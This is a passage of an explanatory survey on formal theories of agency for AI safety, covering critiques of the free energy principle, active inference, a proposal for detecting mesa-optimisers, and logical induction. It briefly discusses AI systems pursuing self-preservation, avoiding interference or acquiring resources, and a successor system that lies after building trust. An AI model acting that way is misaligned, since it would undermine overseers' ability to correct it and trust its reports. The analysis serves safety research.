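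*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses Richens and Everitt's definition of an agent to study the related safety problem of getting a trained system to reveal what it knows about things its developers can't observe. The paper assumes that agents make optimal use of their world models. Real agents may not, and an agent that plans badly from a good model could appear ignorant when tested with the 2025 algorithm. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this and note that probes of the agent's internal activity might find knowledge that their own method misses.

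## Does a statistical boundary make a physical system an agent?

The theorems about world models assume an agent that succeeds at something. The *free energy principle*, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others have developed since 2006, assumes much less. It holds that we can interpret any system that persists and has the right kind of boundary as forming beliefs about its surroundings. This would include bacteria as well as brains. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) describes the principle as an extension of an old idea from cybernetics, that every good regulator of a system must become a model of it. If the principle were right, the same mathematics would identify both an agent's boundary and its beliefs.

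*Active inference* is a model of agents in which perception and action minimise quantities built from free energy. It doesn't depend on the free energy principle, since a programmer can write a robot that works this way whether or not bacteria do. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, say that the faults they found in the principle don't affect such designs. But the two are often hard to separate in practice. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, point out that theories about neurons, bacteria and plants get much of their intellectual and rhetorical support from the principle, even where they don't strictly need it.

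### Two definitions of a blanket

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that makes the inside and outside of a system statistically independent once you know their values. In a causal graph without loops, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. For example, if a fire and a smoke machine can both cause smoke, and smoke can set off an alarm, the fire's blanket is the smoke and the smoke machine. Once you know the state of both, the alarm gives no further information about the fire.

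Friston divides a system and its surroundings into four groups of variables. The external states $\eta$ are the surroundings, and the internal states $\mu$ are the inside of the system. The sensory states $s$ and the active states $a$ lie between them. The internal states do not directly influence the sensory states, and the external states do not directly influence the active states. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2020) gives the example of a bacterium, whose sensory states are the cell's surface and whose active states are the protein filaments underneath.

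Most physical systems have loops, because the inside affects the surroundings, which affect the senses, which affect the inside again. The rule for reading blankets off arrows then stops working, and two definitions come apart. One concerns influence: $\eta$ and $\mu$ never affect each other directly, and the restrictions on $s$ and $a$ hold. The other concerns statistics:

$$p(\eta,\mu\mid s,a)=p(\eta\mid s,a)\,p(\mu\mid s,a).$$

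Biehl and colleagues found that Friston's original 2013 argument defined the boundary by influence, while later papers defined it statistically. They proved that neither definition implies the other. One of their counterexamples has a single variable of each kind, with all permitted influences equally strong and no forbidden ones. Their numbers give a correlation of about 0.15 between the inside and the outside even when both boundary variables are known.

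The inside and outside of a system can stay correlated even when the present state of the boundary is known, because that state doesn't record everything that has passed through the boundary. Suppose a doorbell is silent now but may have rung a minute ago, which would have woken both a dog in the house and a cat in the street. If you find the dog awake, the cat is more likely to be awake too, although the animals can't see or hear each other.

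### From a boundary to a belief

The 2013 argument begins with a system whose state $x=(\eta,s,a,\mu)$ changes according to

$$\dot x=f(x)+\omega,$$

where $f$ is the flow, meaning the predictable part of the change, and $\omega$ is random noise. It assumes that the system has a *steady state*, a fixed probability distribution $p(x)$ over the states it visits. Millidge and colleagues compare this distribution to an organism's phenotype, the recognisable pattern that a living thing keeps up as long as it has a supply of energy. The argument then has six steps, in the reconstruction by Biehl and colleagues.

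1. Write the flow in terms of probability, as $f(x)=(\Gamma+R)\nabla\ln p(x)$. The matrix $\Gamma$ describes a drift towards more probable states. The matrix $R$ describes *solenoidal flow*, a circulation among equally probable states, like a planet going round its orbit. This step assumes that the noise is Gaussian and has no memory, and that both matrices are constant, which is often false for nonlinear systems.
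2. Simplify the flow of the internal states to $f_\mu=(\Gamma_{\mu\mu}+R_{\mu\mu})\nabla_\mu\ln p(s,a,\mu)$, and do the same for the active states. This assumes that no circulation links one group of variables to another.
3. Let each internal state $\mu$ stand for a belief $q(\eta\mid\mu)$ about the surroundings, and define the free energy
$$F(s,a,\mu)=-\ln p(s,a,\mu)+\mathrm{KL}\big[q(\eta\mid\mu)\,\|\,p(\eta\mid s,a,\mu)\big].$$
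The first term is the *surprise*, which is large for improbable states. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the belief approximates the true conditional distribution. It is zero if they match and positive otherwise, so $F$ is never less than the surprise. The argument asserts, in what Friston calls the free energy lemma, that some $q$ lets $F$ replace the surprise in the simplified flow.
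4. Observe that the replacement changes nothing only if the divergence has no effect on the flow, and infer that its gradient is zero.
5. Infer from the zero gradient that the divergence is at its minimum and that the belief therefore equals the true conditional distribution.
6. Interpret this equality as Bayesian inference by the inside about the outside.

If all six steps worked, you could look at the chemistry inside a bacterium and read off a correct probability distribution over what is outside it.

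### Where the argument fails

Biehl and colleagues show that three of these steps fail even for systems that satisfy both definitions of a blanket. The simplified flow is wrong in general, because circulation can link the groups. Some later papers assume that there are no such links. Combined with the definition about influence, this assumption implies that the sensory states no longer affect the inside directly and the active states no longer affect the surroundings directly. The four groups then form an odd chain, outside–sensory–active–inside, in which the sensory states affect the inside only through the active states.

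The free energy lemma also fails, because for some systems no belief of the form $q(\eta\mid\mu)$ meets its requirements. Letting the belief also depend on $s$ and $a$ repairs the lemma but makes it trivial, because the true conditional distribution $p(\eta\mid s,a,\mu)$ can always serve as the belief.

A zero gradient doesn't imply that the belief is correct. If the gradient is zero everywhere, the divergence doesn't change with $\mu$ or $a$, but it can still be large. Biehl and colleagues construct a system in which the gap between the belief and the true distribution can be arbitrarily large.

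Friston and colleagues had already replied to an earlier draft of this critique, writing that some of its observations "are correct and none confound the FEP". They accept that the two definitions differ, but say the principle applies only to systems that satisfy both, a restriction that early papers had not made explicit. They also permit some circulation between the inside and the active states, and between the surroundings and the sensory states, so the sensory states can again affect the inside directly. This is a reasonable repair, but it leaves open how large a class of systems the principle covers.

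Their answer about the clock is that the size of the error doesn't matter as long as it is the same everywhere, though they concede that nothing guarantees it is. They then offer two readings. In the exact reading, the belief equals the true conditional distribution by stipulation. In the approximate reading, the theorist picks a convenient form for the belief, such as a bell curve, and gives up the guarantee that it is correct.

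No counterexample can refute the exact reading, because it is a definition. But it doesn't explain how internal states encode the belief, as Friston and colleagues acknowledge. Any quantity that takes a different value for each state of the boundary, even the pattern of frost on a window, could label the conditional distributions equally well.

In their reply, Friston and colleagues also attribute the belief to the average internal state for a given state of the boundary, rather than to the internal state at a particular moment, as before. They compare this to the way neuroscientists average many brain responses to the same stimulus. Biehl and colleagues treat the result as a different theory, which their counterexamples don't address, but they raise a good objection to it. If you know the state of the boundary, you can calculate this average without looking inside, so it is unclear why the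 belief should be attributed to the inside and not to the boundary.

### How many systems qualify?

Aguilera and colleagues tested the newer theory on about the simplest systems it could apply to. These are linear, so influences add up in proportion, and weakly coupled, so each variable mostly drifts back to its own resting value. With one variable of each kind, the quantity that must be zero for a statistical blanket is approximately

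$$H_{\eta\mu}\approx-\frac{1}{4\varsigma^2}\left(C_{\eta s}C_{\mu s}+C_{\eta a}C_{\mu a}\right),$$

where $C_{\eta s}$ is the strength with which $s$ influences $\eta$, and so on, and $\varsigma^2$ is the strength of the noise. Each product is a case of the doorbell, in which one boundary variable influences both sides. If every influence has strength 0.1, the correlation left over is only about 0.005, so a weakly coupled system nearly has a blanket. An exact blanket requires the products to cancel or vanish. They vanish if each group influences only the next one round a circle, though even there the dependence generally returns when the influences are stronger.

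The condition on circulation is harder to meet. To remove all circulation between groups, the system must again be the chain, with each link equally strong in both directions. If the surroundings affect the senses more than the senses affect the surroundings, the condition fails. Aguilera and colleagues regard such asymmetries as normal in living things and conclude that the requirements hold only in a very narrow range of parameters. The less restrictive version, which allows some circulation, had similar problems.

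Their other main result concerns systems that do meet the requirements. The principle connects free energy to the *average flow*, which is the average rate at which the surroundings change, given the present state of the boundary. Some versions then treat this as the rate at which the most likely state of the surroundings changes. The two can even have opposite signs. Aguilera and colleagues illustrate this with a two-variable system that spirals in towards a resting point. The following equations, with a boundary variable $b$ and equally strong noise in both lines, behave in that way:

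$$\dot\eta=-\eta+3b+\text{noise},\qquad \dot b=-\eta-b+\text{noise}.$$

In the steady state, the most likely value of $\eta$ for a given $b$ is $b/3$. When $b=1$, the average flow of $\eta$ is therefore $-\tfrac13+3\approx2.67$, which points away from the resting point at zero. But $b$ is falling at an average rate of $\tfrac13+1\approx1.33$, so the most likely value of $\eta$ is also falling, at about 0.44. The variable $\eta$ returns to zero, whereas a prediction based on the average flow would have it diverge.

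In the weakly coupled systems without circulation between groups, the average flow of the surroundings is zero to a first approximation, while their most likely state keeps moving. To that approximation, the average flow matches the movement of the most likely state only if there is no noise and the agent observes its surroundings without affecting them. In a simulation of nearly this case, with very little noise, the predicted and actual paths still diverged.

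More cautiously, Friston and colleagues claim that systems look like Bayesian reasoners only on average. Aguilera and colleagues compare this to saying that the members of a species maximise their fitness on average. That may be true, but it doesn't help much to predict what one animal will do next, because that depends on the animal's own history.

### Large systems and long histories

Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues (2022) report in *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* that Friston replied that linear dynamics describe living systems poorly. They therefore looked for blankets in two nonlinear systems, each with six variables and no direct influence between the inside and the outside.

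One was a pair of linked Lorenz systems, a standard example of chaos. Friston and others had found a blanket in this pair by approximating its steady state with a bell curve. Without the approximation, ten million simulated runs showed that the inside and outside remained dependent. Conor Heins is an author of both papers, and the later paper notes that the earlier one never claimed a blanket for the true system.

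The other was a network of six switches that flip at random under one another's influence. When the influences were equal in both directions, the network settled into equilibrium and had a perfect blanket. When they were unequal, the blanket disappeared, and networks further from equilibrium tended to be further from having a blanket. This is a difficulty for the principle, because living things stay out of equilibrium.

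Six variables is very few, and defenders of the principle argue that blankets are common in large systems. *One person's modus ponens* (Ramstead, 2022) cites a proof by Dalton Sakthivadivel that the probability of finding a blanket between parts of a system approaches 1 as the number of variables grows. The proof concerns "soft" blankets, which allow some dependence across the boundary. A blanket index, which measures how far a system is from a perfect blanket, tends to zero as the system grows. The 2022 critique calls it speculation that high dimensionality guarantees blankets, and recommends extending its tests to larger systems.

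If the claim about large systems is right, the principle would cover nearly everything big, including boulders, so having a blanket would be no sign of agency. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem likewise fails to exclude the creature that only twitches. Ramstead might well accept this, since he presents the blanket as a definition of a thing, not of an agent. He also reports that theorists can convert any free-energy model of a system's beliefs into a maximum-entropy model of its physical states. Maximum-entropy models are a standard tool in physics and assume as little as possible beyond the data. He takes the conversion to support the free-energy description. But if the two models are equivalent, describing the system in terms of beliefs adds no predictions, and the reason to do so is convenience.

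Ramstead concedes many of the criticisms of the steady-state version but says it is only one of several versions. Friston and others have also stated the principle for *paths*, which are whole histories of states and need not come from a steady state. Using histories solves the doorbell problem. If you know every ring the bell ever made, you learn nothing more about the cat by finding the dog awake. In general, the inside and the outside are independent given the boundary's whole history if they influence each other only through the boundary and their noise and starting points are independent. That still doesn't show that the inside draws the right conclusions from what crosses the boundary, since the independence would hold even if the dog slept through every ring.

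The original lemma is false as stated, and critics and defenders still disagree about how much the weaker versions are worth. People can use active inference without settling this dispute. Levine's 2026 survey introduces it with an agent that already has a world model, a set of observations and a set of actions, and doesn't use Markov blankets.

### Perception in active inference

An active-inference agent has the same kind of world model as the standard utility maximiser. The difference in how it updates its beliefs is that it may not be able to represent every possible belief, or to calculate the exact one. Write $\bar q(x,z)$ for the probability that it gave, before looking, to the hidden state $z$ together with the observation $x$. After seeing $x$, it adopts the available belief $q$ with the lowest *variational free energy*:

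$$F(q,x)=\mathbb E_q\big[\ln q(z)-\ln\bar q(x,z)\big]=\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\bar q(\cdot\mid x)\big)-\ln\bar q(x).$$

The last term of the right-hand form is the surprise of the observation, which the agent can no longer change, so the best it can do is bring $q$ close to the exact Bayesian answer $\bar q(\cdot\mid x)$. The middle form takes less computation because it doesn't require the total probability of the observation, which is a sum over every possible hidden state.

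In the earlier example, a drone gave equal probability to two doors until a camera that is right nine times in ten indicated the left one. The exact probability of the left door is then 90 per cent, and the surprise is $\ln 2\approx0.69$. The drone's free energy would be 1.20 if it kept its old belief of 50 per cent, 0.85 at 70 per cent, and 0.69, the minimum, at 90 per cent. If the drone could store only 50, 70 or 99 per cent, it would choose 99, with a free energy of 0.76. For two doors, calculating the exact probability is as easy as minimizing free energy, but for a city map with millions of possible states it is harder.

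### Goals as predictions

Action requires a goal, and active inference writes the goal as a probability distribution $g$ over observations. An observation that the agent wants has a high probability under $g$. In Levine's example, a creature whose $g$ puts nearly all its weight on a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising and puts on a coat. The agent scores each policy $\pi$ by its *expected free energy* and picks one with a low score:

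$$\mathcal F(\pi)=\sum_t\mathbb E_\pi\big[-\ln g(x_t)\big]-\sum_t I_\pi(z_t;x_t).$$

The first sum is the agent's expected surprise, measured against its goal. The second is the *mutual information* between the hidden state and the observation, which is how much the agent expects to learn.

Minimising the first sum alone is the same as maximising expected utility, where the utility is $u=\sum_t\ln g(x_t)$. Conversely, any bounded utility on observations equals $\ln g$ plus a constant, for some distribution $g$. For example, a drone with utility 1 for seeing the pizza delivered and 0 for not seeing it has $g=0.73$ for the first observation and 0.27 for the second.

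Active inference adds the second sum, which makes an agent value information for its own sake, whereas a utility maximiser values information only if it might lead to a better decision later. Suppose a drone has one move left before it switches off for good. It can sit on its charger or fly past a house and read a sign that points left or right. It assigns equal probability to the two directions, and its camera reads the sign correctly nine times in ten. Its goal distribution gives 0.4 to the observation "charging" and 0.3 to each reading of the sign.

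| Move | Expected surprise | Expected information | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sit on the charger | 0.916 | 0 | 0.916 |
| Read the sign | 1.204 | 0.368 | 0.836 |

The active-inference drone reads the sign, although it will never use what it learns. A utility maximiser with $u=\ln g$ would stay on the charger. If the camera is right only three times in four, the expected information falls to 0.13, and the active-inference drone also stays on the charger.

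Levine describes the information term as a substitute for planning that takes less computation. Working out exactly when a fact will be useful can require searching a huge number of possible futures, but an agent that seeks information for its own sake will often learn useful facts without that search. The information term also helps to answer an old objection, that an agent which minimises surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. An agent would do this if it measured surprise only against its own predictions, but a hungry agent whose goal distribution favours the taste of food will find the dark room surprising.

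The term also affects what utility means. In the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, doubling every utility changes nothing, but here it can change what the agent does. The drone's preference for charging is worth $\ln(0.4/0.3)\approx0.29$, less than the 0.37 it gains by reading the sign. Doubling the utilities raises the value of that preference to 0.58, and the drone stays on the charger. Two utility functions that the classical theory treats as the same can therefore describe different active-inference agents, so the designer has to decide how much a unit of information is worth.

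### What this has settled about alignment

The free energy principle would help with alignment if it could identify an AI system's goals and beliefs from its physical behaviour. Friston and colleagues say that a system's steady state encodes its goals, so that its goal states are the ones it tends to occupy. This criterion can't distinguish a goal from a habitual mistake, such as a drone regularly landing on a highway that its map mislabels.

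The exact reading attributes correct conditional beliefs to every system it covers, but the drone is dangerous because its belief is wrong. The boundary of a single AI model is also fairly clear, since text or camera images come in and text or commands go out. Its overseers need to know what happens in between.

Friston and colleagues say that describing existing systems is in itself "just a theoretical exercise", and that the principle becomes more interesting when engineers use it to build something. An engineer can write down the states she wants a system to occupy and then derive equations of motion that approximately keep it there. She has then chosen the goal, and, as with any other approach to design, it remains to be seen whether the system pursues that goal and whether it was a good choice.

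The translation into expected utility is a result about how two descriptions of agents are related, and anyone can check it in a few lines. It means that most worries about utility maximisers carry over. For example, in the version Levine presents, the goal concerns observations rather than the world, so a drone whose goal is to see a delivered pizza could satisfy it with a photograph of one taped over its camera.

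The information term also limits how far earlier results apply to such agents. Under Everitt and colleagues' graphical criterion, the sign has no value of information for the drone that is about to switch off, since no utility depends on the sign's content, but the drone reads it anyway. If the sign were a private letter, an engineer who relied on that criterion would have declared the design safe. The theorem that recovers a causal model from an agent's choices likewise assumes an agent with low regret for a known utility, and an agent that gives up utility to learn things may not qualify. Curiosity could also be useful, for instance if it made an assistant ask its users what they want. Whether it is harmful or useful depends on which hidden states the designer includes in the world model.

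Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, goes further and uses these ideas to define agency for AI safety. The target is the *mesa-optimiser*, a trained system that pursues an objective of its own, possibly different from the one its developers trained it on. An agent, in this definition, sustains itself by balancing two drives:

- *Curiosity* concerns prediction error. The agent seeks out situations that its model predicts badly, in order to improve the model.
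- *Empowerment* is the greatest possible mutual information between a sequence of the agent's actions and the state that follows. A robot that can reliably go through any of four open doors has an empowerment of $\ln4\approx1.39$. If someone locks all the doors, or if the robot ends up in a random room whatever it does, its empowerment is 0.

Kapelko compares these drives with six goals that researchers expect many kinds of advanced AI to share. Acquiring resources and avoiding interference count as empowerment, self-preservation counts as both drives, and each of the other three counts as one or the other. A system with many reliable options is plausibly harder to stop. But Kapelko makes the comparison informally, by matching names in a table, and admits that the definition rests on "rather weak formal grounds".

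The formula adds the two drives into a single loss for the agent to minimise, but the agent is supposed to maximise empowerment, so that term should have a negative weight. Nothing determines how large the weights should be.

The paper also argues that agency is likely to emerge spontaneously when developers train large models. It bases this partly on a calculation that a network with 20 layers and ten billion parameters could match the ideal agentic function to within $10^{-360}$. The calculation takes a lower bound on the number of parameters needed for a given accuracy and treats it as exact. At most, this gives a limit on accuracy that such a network could not beat. It doesn't show that training would approach this limit or favour this function over any other.

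Kapelko proposes detecting mesa-optimisers by measuring the distance between the reward function implied by a system's behaviour and that of an ideal agent. An investigator would first have to work out the system's reward function, which is usually what she is trying to discover. The measure might also miss the system she is most worried about. A drone that tries only to land on the highway, without seeking information or keeping its options open, could be far from the ideal agent and still cause a crash.

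## How can a reasoner assign odds to unproved mathematics?

Active inference allows for an agent that can't calculate the exact Bayesian answer and uses an approximation instead. The exact answer follows from what the agent already knows, so the agent is uncertain about mathematics as well as about the world. Ordinary probability theory can't represent uncertainty about mathematics.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a computer whose program you know but whose output you don't. If the output depends on a coin toss you didn't see, you can only learn it by observation. If the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, you could find the output by calculation alone. Researchers call this second kind of uncertainty *logical uncertainty*.

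If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A under the laws of probability. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7. This is then a mathematical truth, and in formal logic every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". So anyone who obeys the laws of probability must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

The usual argument for these laws is that people who break them will accept a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that is certain to lose money. But a bookmaker who has calculated the digit can make a Dutch book against anyone who hasn't, so avoiding every Dutch book requires knowing all of mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that their reasoner avoid unlimited losses to bookmakers who also have limited time to calculate.

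### A market in theorems

A program called a *deductive process* runs in the background and produces a growing list of proved sentences, $D_1\subseteq D_2\subseteq\dots$. For example, $D_n$ could contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most $n$ characters. On day $n$ the reasoner gives each sentence $\phi$ a price $\mathbb P_n(\phi)$ between 0 and 1, and has to buy and sell shares in $\phi$ at that price. A share is worth \$1 if $\phi$ is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 75 cents expresses a probability of 75 per cent.

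A *trader* is a program that produces a trading strategy on each day $n$, in a number of steps that grows at most polynomially with $n$ (like $n^3$, but not like $2^n$). The strategy sets how many shares to buy or sell as a function of all prices so far, including today's. The function must be continuous, so a tiny change in a price only slightly changes the number of shares traded.

The process may never decide some of the sentences a trader holds, so the definition needs a way to value undecided shares. Call a *plausible world* on day $n$ any way of making sentences true or false that makes everything in $D_n$ true and respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". Write $T_i$ for the trade on day $i$, including the cash, and $\mathbb W(\cdot)$ for its value in world $\mathbb W$. The trader *exploits* the market if the set

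$$\Big\{\mathbb W\Big(\sum_{i\le n}T_i\Big)\ :\ n\ge 1,\ \mathbb W\text{ plausible on day }n\Big\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. Its possible losses are then limited and its possible gains are not. A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of prices that no such trader exploits.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most \$5 and gains 50 cents a day from then on. Traders can also profit from sentences that the process will never decide. Suppose the process proves "$\phi$ or $\psi$" but can't prove either alone. A trader that buys ten shares of $\phi$ at 20 cents and ten of $\psi$ at 30 cents pays \$5 for holdings worth at least \$10 in every plausible world.

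### Setting the day's prices

An algorithm for this has to choose prices while the traders' orders depend on those prices. If traders could buy the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other price, they would profit whatever the price was. Requiring continuous strategies prevents this, because a continuous strategy that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

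The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues has three parts:

1. It gives each trader a budget of $b$ dollars, and scales down the trader's orders so that it can't lose more than $b$ in any plausible world. It does this for every whole number $b$.
2. It pools these budgeted traders into one, giving trader number $k$ with budget $b$ a weight of $2^{-k-b}$. With these weights the whole pool can never lose more than \$2, so if any one trader had unlimited gains, the pool would too. Only the first $n$ traders take part on day $n$.
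3. It finds prices at which the pool can gain almost nothing.

The last part relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which any continuous map from a cube to itself leaves at least one point where it was. Here a point of the cube is a list of prices $V$, and the map adds to each price the number of shares the pool would buy, or subtracts the number it would sell, without letting the price leave the range from 0 to 1:

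$$V(\phi)\ \mapsto\ \max\big(0,\min(1,\ V(\phi)+T_n(V)[\phi])\big).$$

At a fixed point, the pool buys only sentences that cost \$1 and sells only sentences that cost nothing, and neither trade can make a profit. For example, if the pool would order $2-20p$ shares of a sentence at price $p$, the fixed-point price is 10 cents, where it orders none. The algorithm finds rational prices close enough to the fixed point that the pool gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$, which adds up to less than \$1 over all time.

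The program requires an enormous amount of computation. It lists possible price tables one after another and checks each against every way of assigning true or false to the traded sentences. For 30 sentences, that means over a billion checks per table. The existence proof guarantees that the search ends, but gives no useful limit on how long it takes.

Some of this running time is unavoidable, because no logical inductor can run in polynomial time. If one did, a trader could run the same program to learn today's price for the sentence "this sentence's price today is below 50 cents" before placing its order. It would buy one share if the price was below 50 cents and sell one otherwise, making at least 50 cents each time. The continuity rule allows this because the order is a fixed number of shares. By waiting for each bet to settle before making another, the trader would exploit the market.

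### The price of a distant 7

A program can calculate the $n$th digit of π in polynomial time, so the probability that a logical inductor assigns on day $n$ to "the $n$th digit of π is a 7" ends up close to the correct value, 0 or 1. Garrabrant and colleagues use much later digits to give an example in which the probability settles near one tenth. On day $n$, the claim is about digit number $\mathrm{Ack}(n,n)$, where Ack is the Ackermann function. In one standard version, $\mathrm{Ack}(n,n)$ is 3, 7 and 61 for $n=1$, 2 and 3, and the next value is far too long to write out.

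Suppose the price of each new claim were always 15 cents. A trader could sell one share, wait for the deductive process to work out the digit, then sell a share in the latest claim, and so on. If one digit in ten is a 7, a thousand settled sales bring in \$150 and cost about \$100. Because the trader never has more than one bet open and the proportion of 7s tends to one tenth, its losses along the way are bounded while its gains grow without limit. At 6 cents it would buy instead, paying \$60 for a thousand shares that return about \$100. The same approach works when the price varies, since a trader can wait for days when it is above 11 cents or below 9. So there can be only finitely many such days.

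The general theorem needs a definition of "unpredictable". A sequence of sentences is *pseudorandom* with frequency $p$ if the fraction of true ones tends to $p$ on every infinite selection that an efficient method can pick out, even a method that looks at the market's prices. For a sequence that a program can write down efficiently, and whose sentences the process eventually decides, it follows that

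$$\mathbb P_n(\phi_n)\to p.$$

The one-tenth probability assumes that the distant digits of π are this unpredictable, which nobody has proved. The probability of each individual claim moves to 0 or 1 after the process has found the digit.

This trader would correct a wrong price very slowly. By any known method of calculation, its fourth bet would not settle within the lifetime of the universe. Other traders might correct the price faster by generalising from nearer digits, but the theorem doesn't specify how soon.

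### What else the criterion implies

Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that people have wanted from reasoning about unproved mathematics. They designed their algorithm to have two of these, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten others follow.

Every price converges to a limit $\mathbb P_\infty(\phi)$, because otherwise a trader could profit from the endless swings by buying low and selling high. The limits obey all the laws of probability, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every contradiction. Having the right limits for theorems is not very impressive, though, because a program could do the same by giving every sentence a price of 0 until a proof is found and 1 afterward.

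It is harder to get prices right before the proofs arrive. If $\phi_1,\phi_2,\dots$ are all theorems, and a program can write down the $n$th one in polynomial time, then

$$\mathbb P_n(\phi_n)\to 1,$$

however long the proofs are. Imagine a very slow program that outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although the axioms don't prove this in general. The only way to check input $n$ may be to run the program, which could take until day $2^n$. The price of "the output on input $n$ is 0, 1 or 2" still approaches \$1 by day $n$. The prices of the three separate outputs approach a total of \$1 as well. If each stayed at 40 cents, a trader could keep selling one share of each for \$1.20 and paying out \$1.

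Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to Hardy's experience with the mathematician Ramanujan, who often produced formulas without proofs. After Hardy had verified enough of them, he had good reason to believe the next one before he could prove it.

Calibration is guaranteed only conditionally. If the fraction of true claims among those given a probability of about 80 per cent converges, it converges to about 80 per cent, but it may never converge. Suppose claims come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and a single unpredictable digit determines whether all the claims in a block are true or all are false. A sensible reasoner gives every claim a probability of one half. If the block of 1,000 is true, at least 90 per cent of the claims so far are true, and if the next block is false, that share falls to at most 10 per cent. For such sequences the theorem guarantees only that the average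 error keeps returning towards zero. A stronger version guarantees that the error converges to zero if the reasoner considers only claims spaced far enough apart for it to learn each answer before assigning a probability to the next.

If the axioms can neither prove nor refute a sentence, its limiting price is strictly between 0 and 1. Otherwise a trader with \$1 could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25, another at 12.5 and so on as the price fell, and in some plausible world each share would be worth a dollar. One such sentence is "Peano arithmetic contains no contradiction", assuming it is true. For any computable function $f$, the price of "there is no contradiction with a proof of at most $f(n)$ symbols" tends to \$1, but the price of the unrestricted claim doesn't. So a logical inductor can become confident of every instance of a general claim without becoming certain of the claim.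 Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method with coherent limits can avoid this.

Nearly all the proofs show that if the prices lacked the property in question, some efficient trader would profit. Since the definition rules out every such trader, proving a property only requires finding a suitable trading strategy. The existence theorem is the deeper result, because it wasn't obvious that any program could set prices that none of these traders could profit from. Deriving calibration and self-knowledge is still a substantial result, since the definition mentions neither.

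### Trusting a later self, a successor or a program

An AI system that will keep thinking or build another system needs some reason to trust conclusions it hasn't reached yet. Strong self-trust is impossible in formal proof because a consistent system like Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency (Gödel's second incompleteness theorem). Logical inductors use probabilities to achieve a weaker form of self-trust.

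Let $f(n)$ be a later day. For sentences that a program can write down efficiently, today's price approaches today's expectation of the later price:

$$\mathbb P_n(\phi_n)-\mathbb E_n\big[\mathbb P_{f(n)}(\phi_n)\big]\to 0.$$

If the reasoner thinks tomorrow's price is equally likely to be 90 or 30 cents, then today's price should be 60. A second theorem is, very roughly,

$$\mathbb E_{\text{now}}\big[\phi\mid \mathbb P_{\text{later}}(\phi)>p\big]\gtrsim p.$$

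So even if a logical inductor now assigns $\phi$ a low probability, its conditional probability for $\phi$, given that it will later assign $\phi$ more than 95 per cent, is at least about 95 per cent.

Self-referential sentences need an exception. Suppose $\phi$ is "my price on day $f(n)$ will be below 50 cents". Given that the later price is 50 cents or more, $\phi$ is false, so the reasoner should now disagree with its later self. The exact theorem therefore replaces the sharp threshold $p$ with a slightly blurred one. The market's prices for such sentences approach the threshold in the sentence (here 50 cents) so closely that no efficient trader can predict which side of it a price will fall on.

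The question of whether an AI system has reason to trust its future conclusions arises independently of traders and prices, and the theorems partly answer it. Their answer applies to an algorithm that keeps running with the same deductive process. A successor with a different design is closer to the case of Ramanujan. If it generates its claims in polynomial time and every one of them is a theorem, the prices come to reflect that. A successor that told the truth a million times and then lied wouldn't meet this condition, but its claims could still have high prices under the criterion until it lied. The theorems also cover only beliefs, and an agent that builds a successor needs to know what the successor will want.

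A related problem is predicting what a program will do when nobody has had time to run it. Levine considers an agent that can read another program's source code and has to guess whether it will cooperate. Some programs cooperate by using Löb's theorem to find proofs about each other, but this gives them only a yes or a no within the time allowed. A logical inductor would give a degree of confidence while the search continued.

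Garrabrant and colleagues prove something similar about programs that never stop. Suppose another program can efficiently list a sequence of such programs, one for each day. The probability that the reasoner assigns on day $n$ to "today's program stops within $f(n)$ steps" tends to 0 for any computable $f$, even when the axioms can't prove that the programs run forever. An overseer could apply this result to file deletion by considering modified programs that stop only at the first deletion. But the theorem concerns long-run behaviour over an infinite list, and she usually has one program and one deadline.

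### What the guarantees leave out

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if all its prices on day 23 are changed to 0. The same is true if its prices are absurd for the first trillion days. Any finite record of prices is therefore compatible with the criterion, so no test of a real system could show whether the system satisfies it. This is a serious weakness for anyone who wants to apply the theorems to a system that could be built. A calibration result with an explicit error bound after a million predictions would be more useful, even if it covered far fewer sentences.

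The researchers call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It also has no way to direct its effort towards the questions that matter for a decision, whereas a person deciding whether to cross a bridge would check the calculations about the bridge first. A shorter version of the paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), adds that the way prices change is not very transparent. An overseer who wanted to know why a price had risen would have to search the trades of a huge pool of programs.

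Choosing between actions raises a further difficulty. A deterministic agent that compares its options has to consider what would happen if its program produced an output that it will not in fact produce. The natural approach is to use conditional prices:

$$\mathbb P_n(\phi\mid\psi)=\frac{\mathbb P_n(\phi\wedge\psi)}{\mathbb P_n(\psi)}.$$

Conditioning on $\psi$ works well if $\psi$ is consistent with the axioms, and the conditional prices are then a logical inductor for the axioms with $\psi$ added. But suppose $\psi$ is "this drone's program outputs *land on the highway*", and the deductive process proves that it doesn't. Then $\psi$ holds in no plausible world, so no trader can have unlimited gains in one, and the criterion allows any conditional price. The drone could correctly conclude that it won't land on the highway and still have no sensible estimate of what would happen if it did.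 Mathematicians can reason about such cases, for example by naming specific consequences that would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their progress on this problem as "interesting but unclear".

### Markets for other claims

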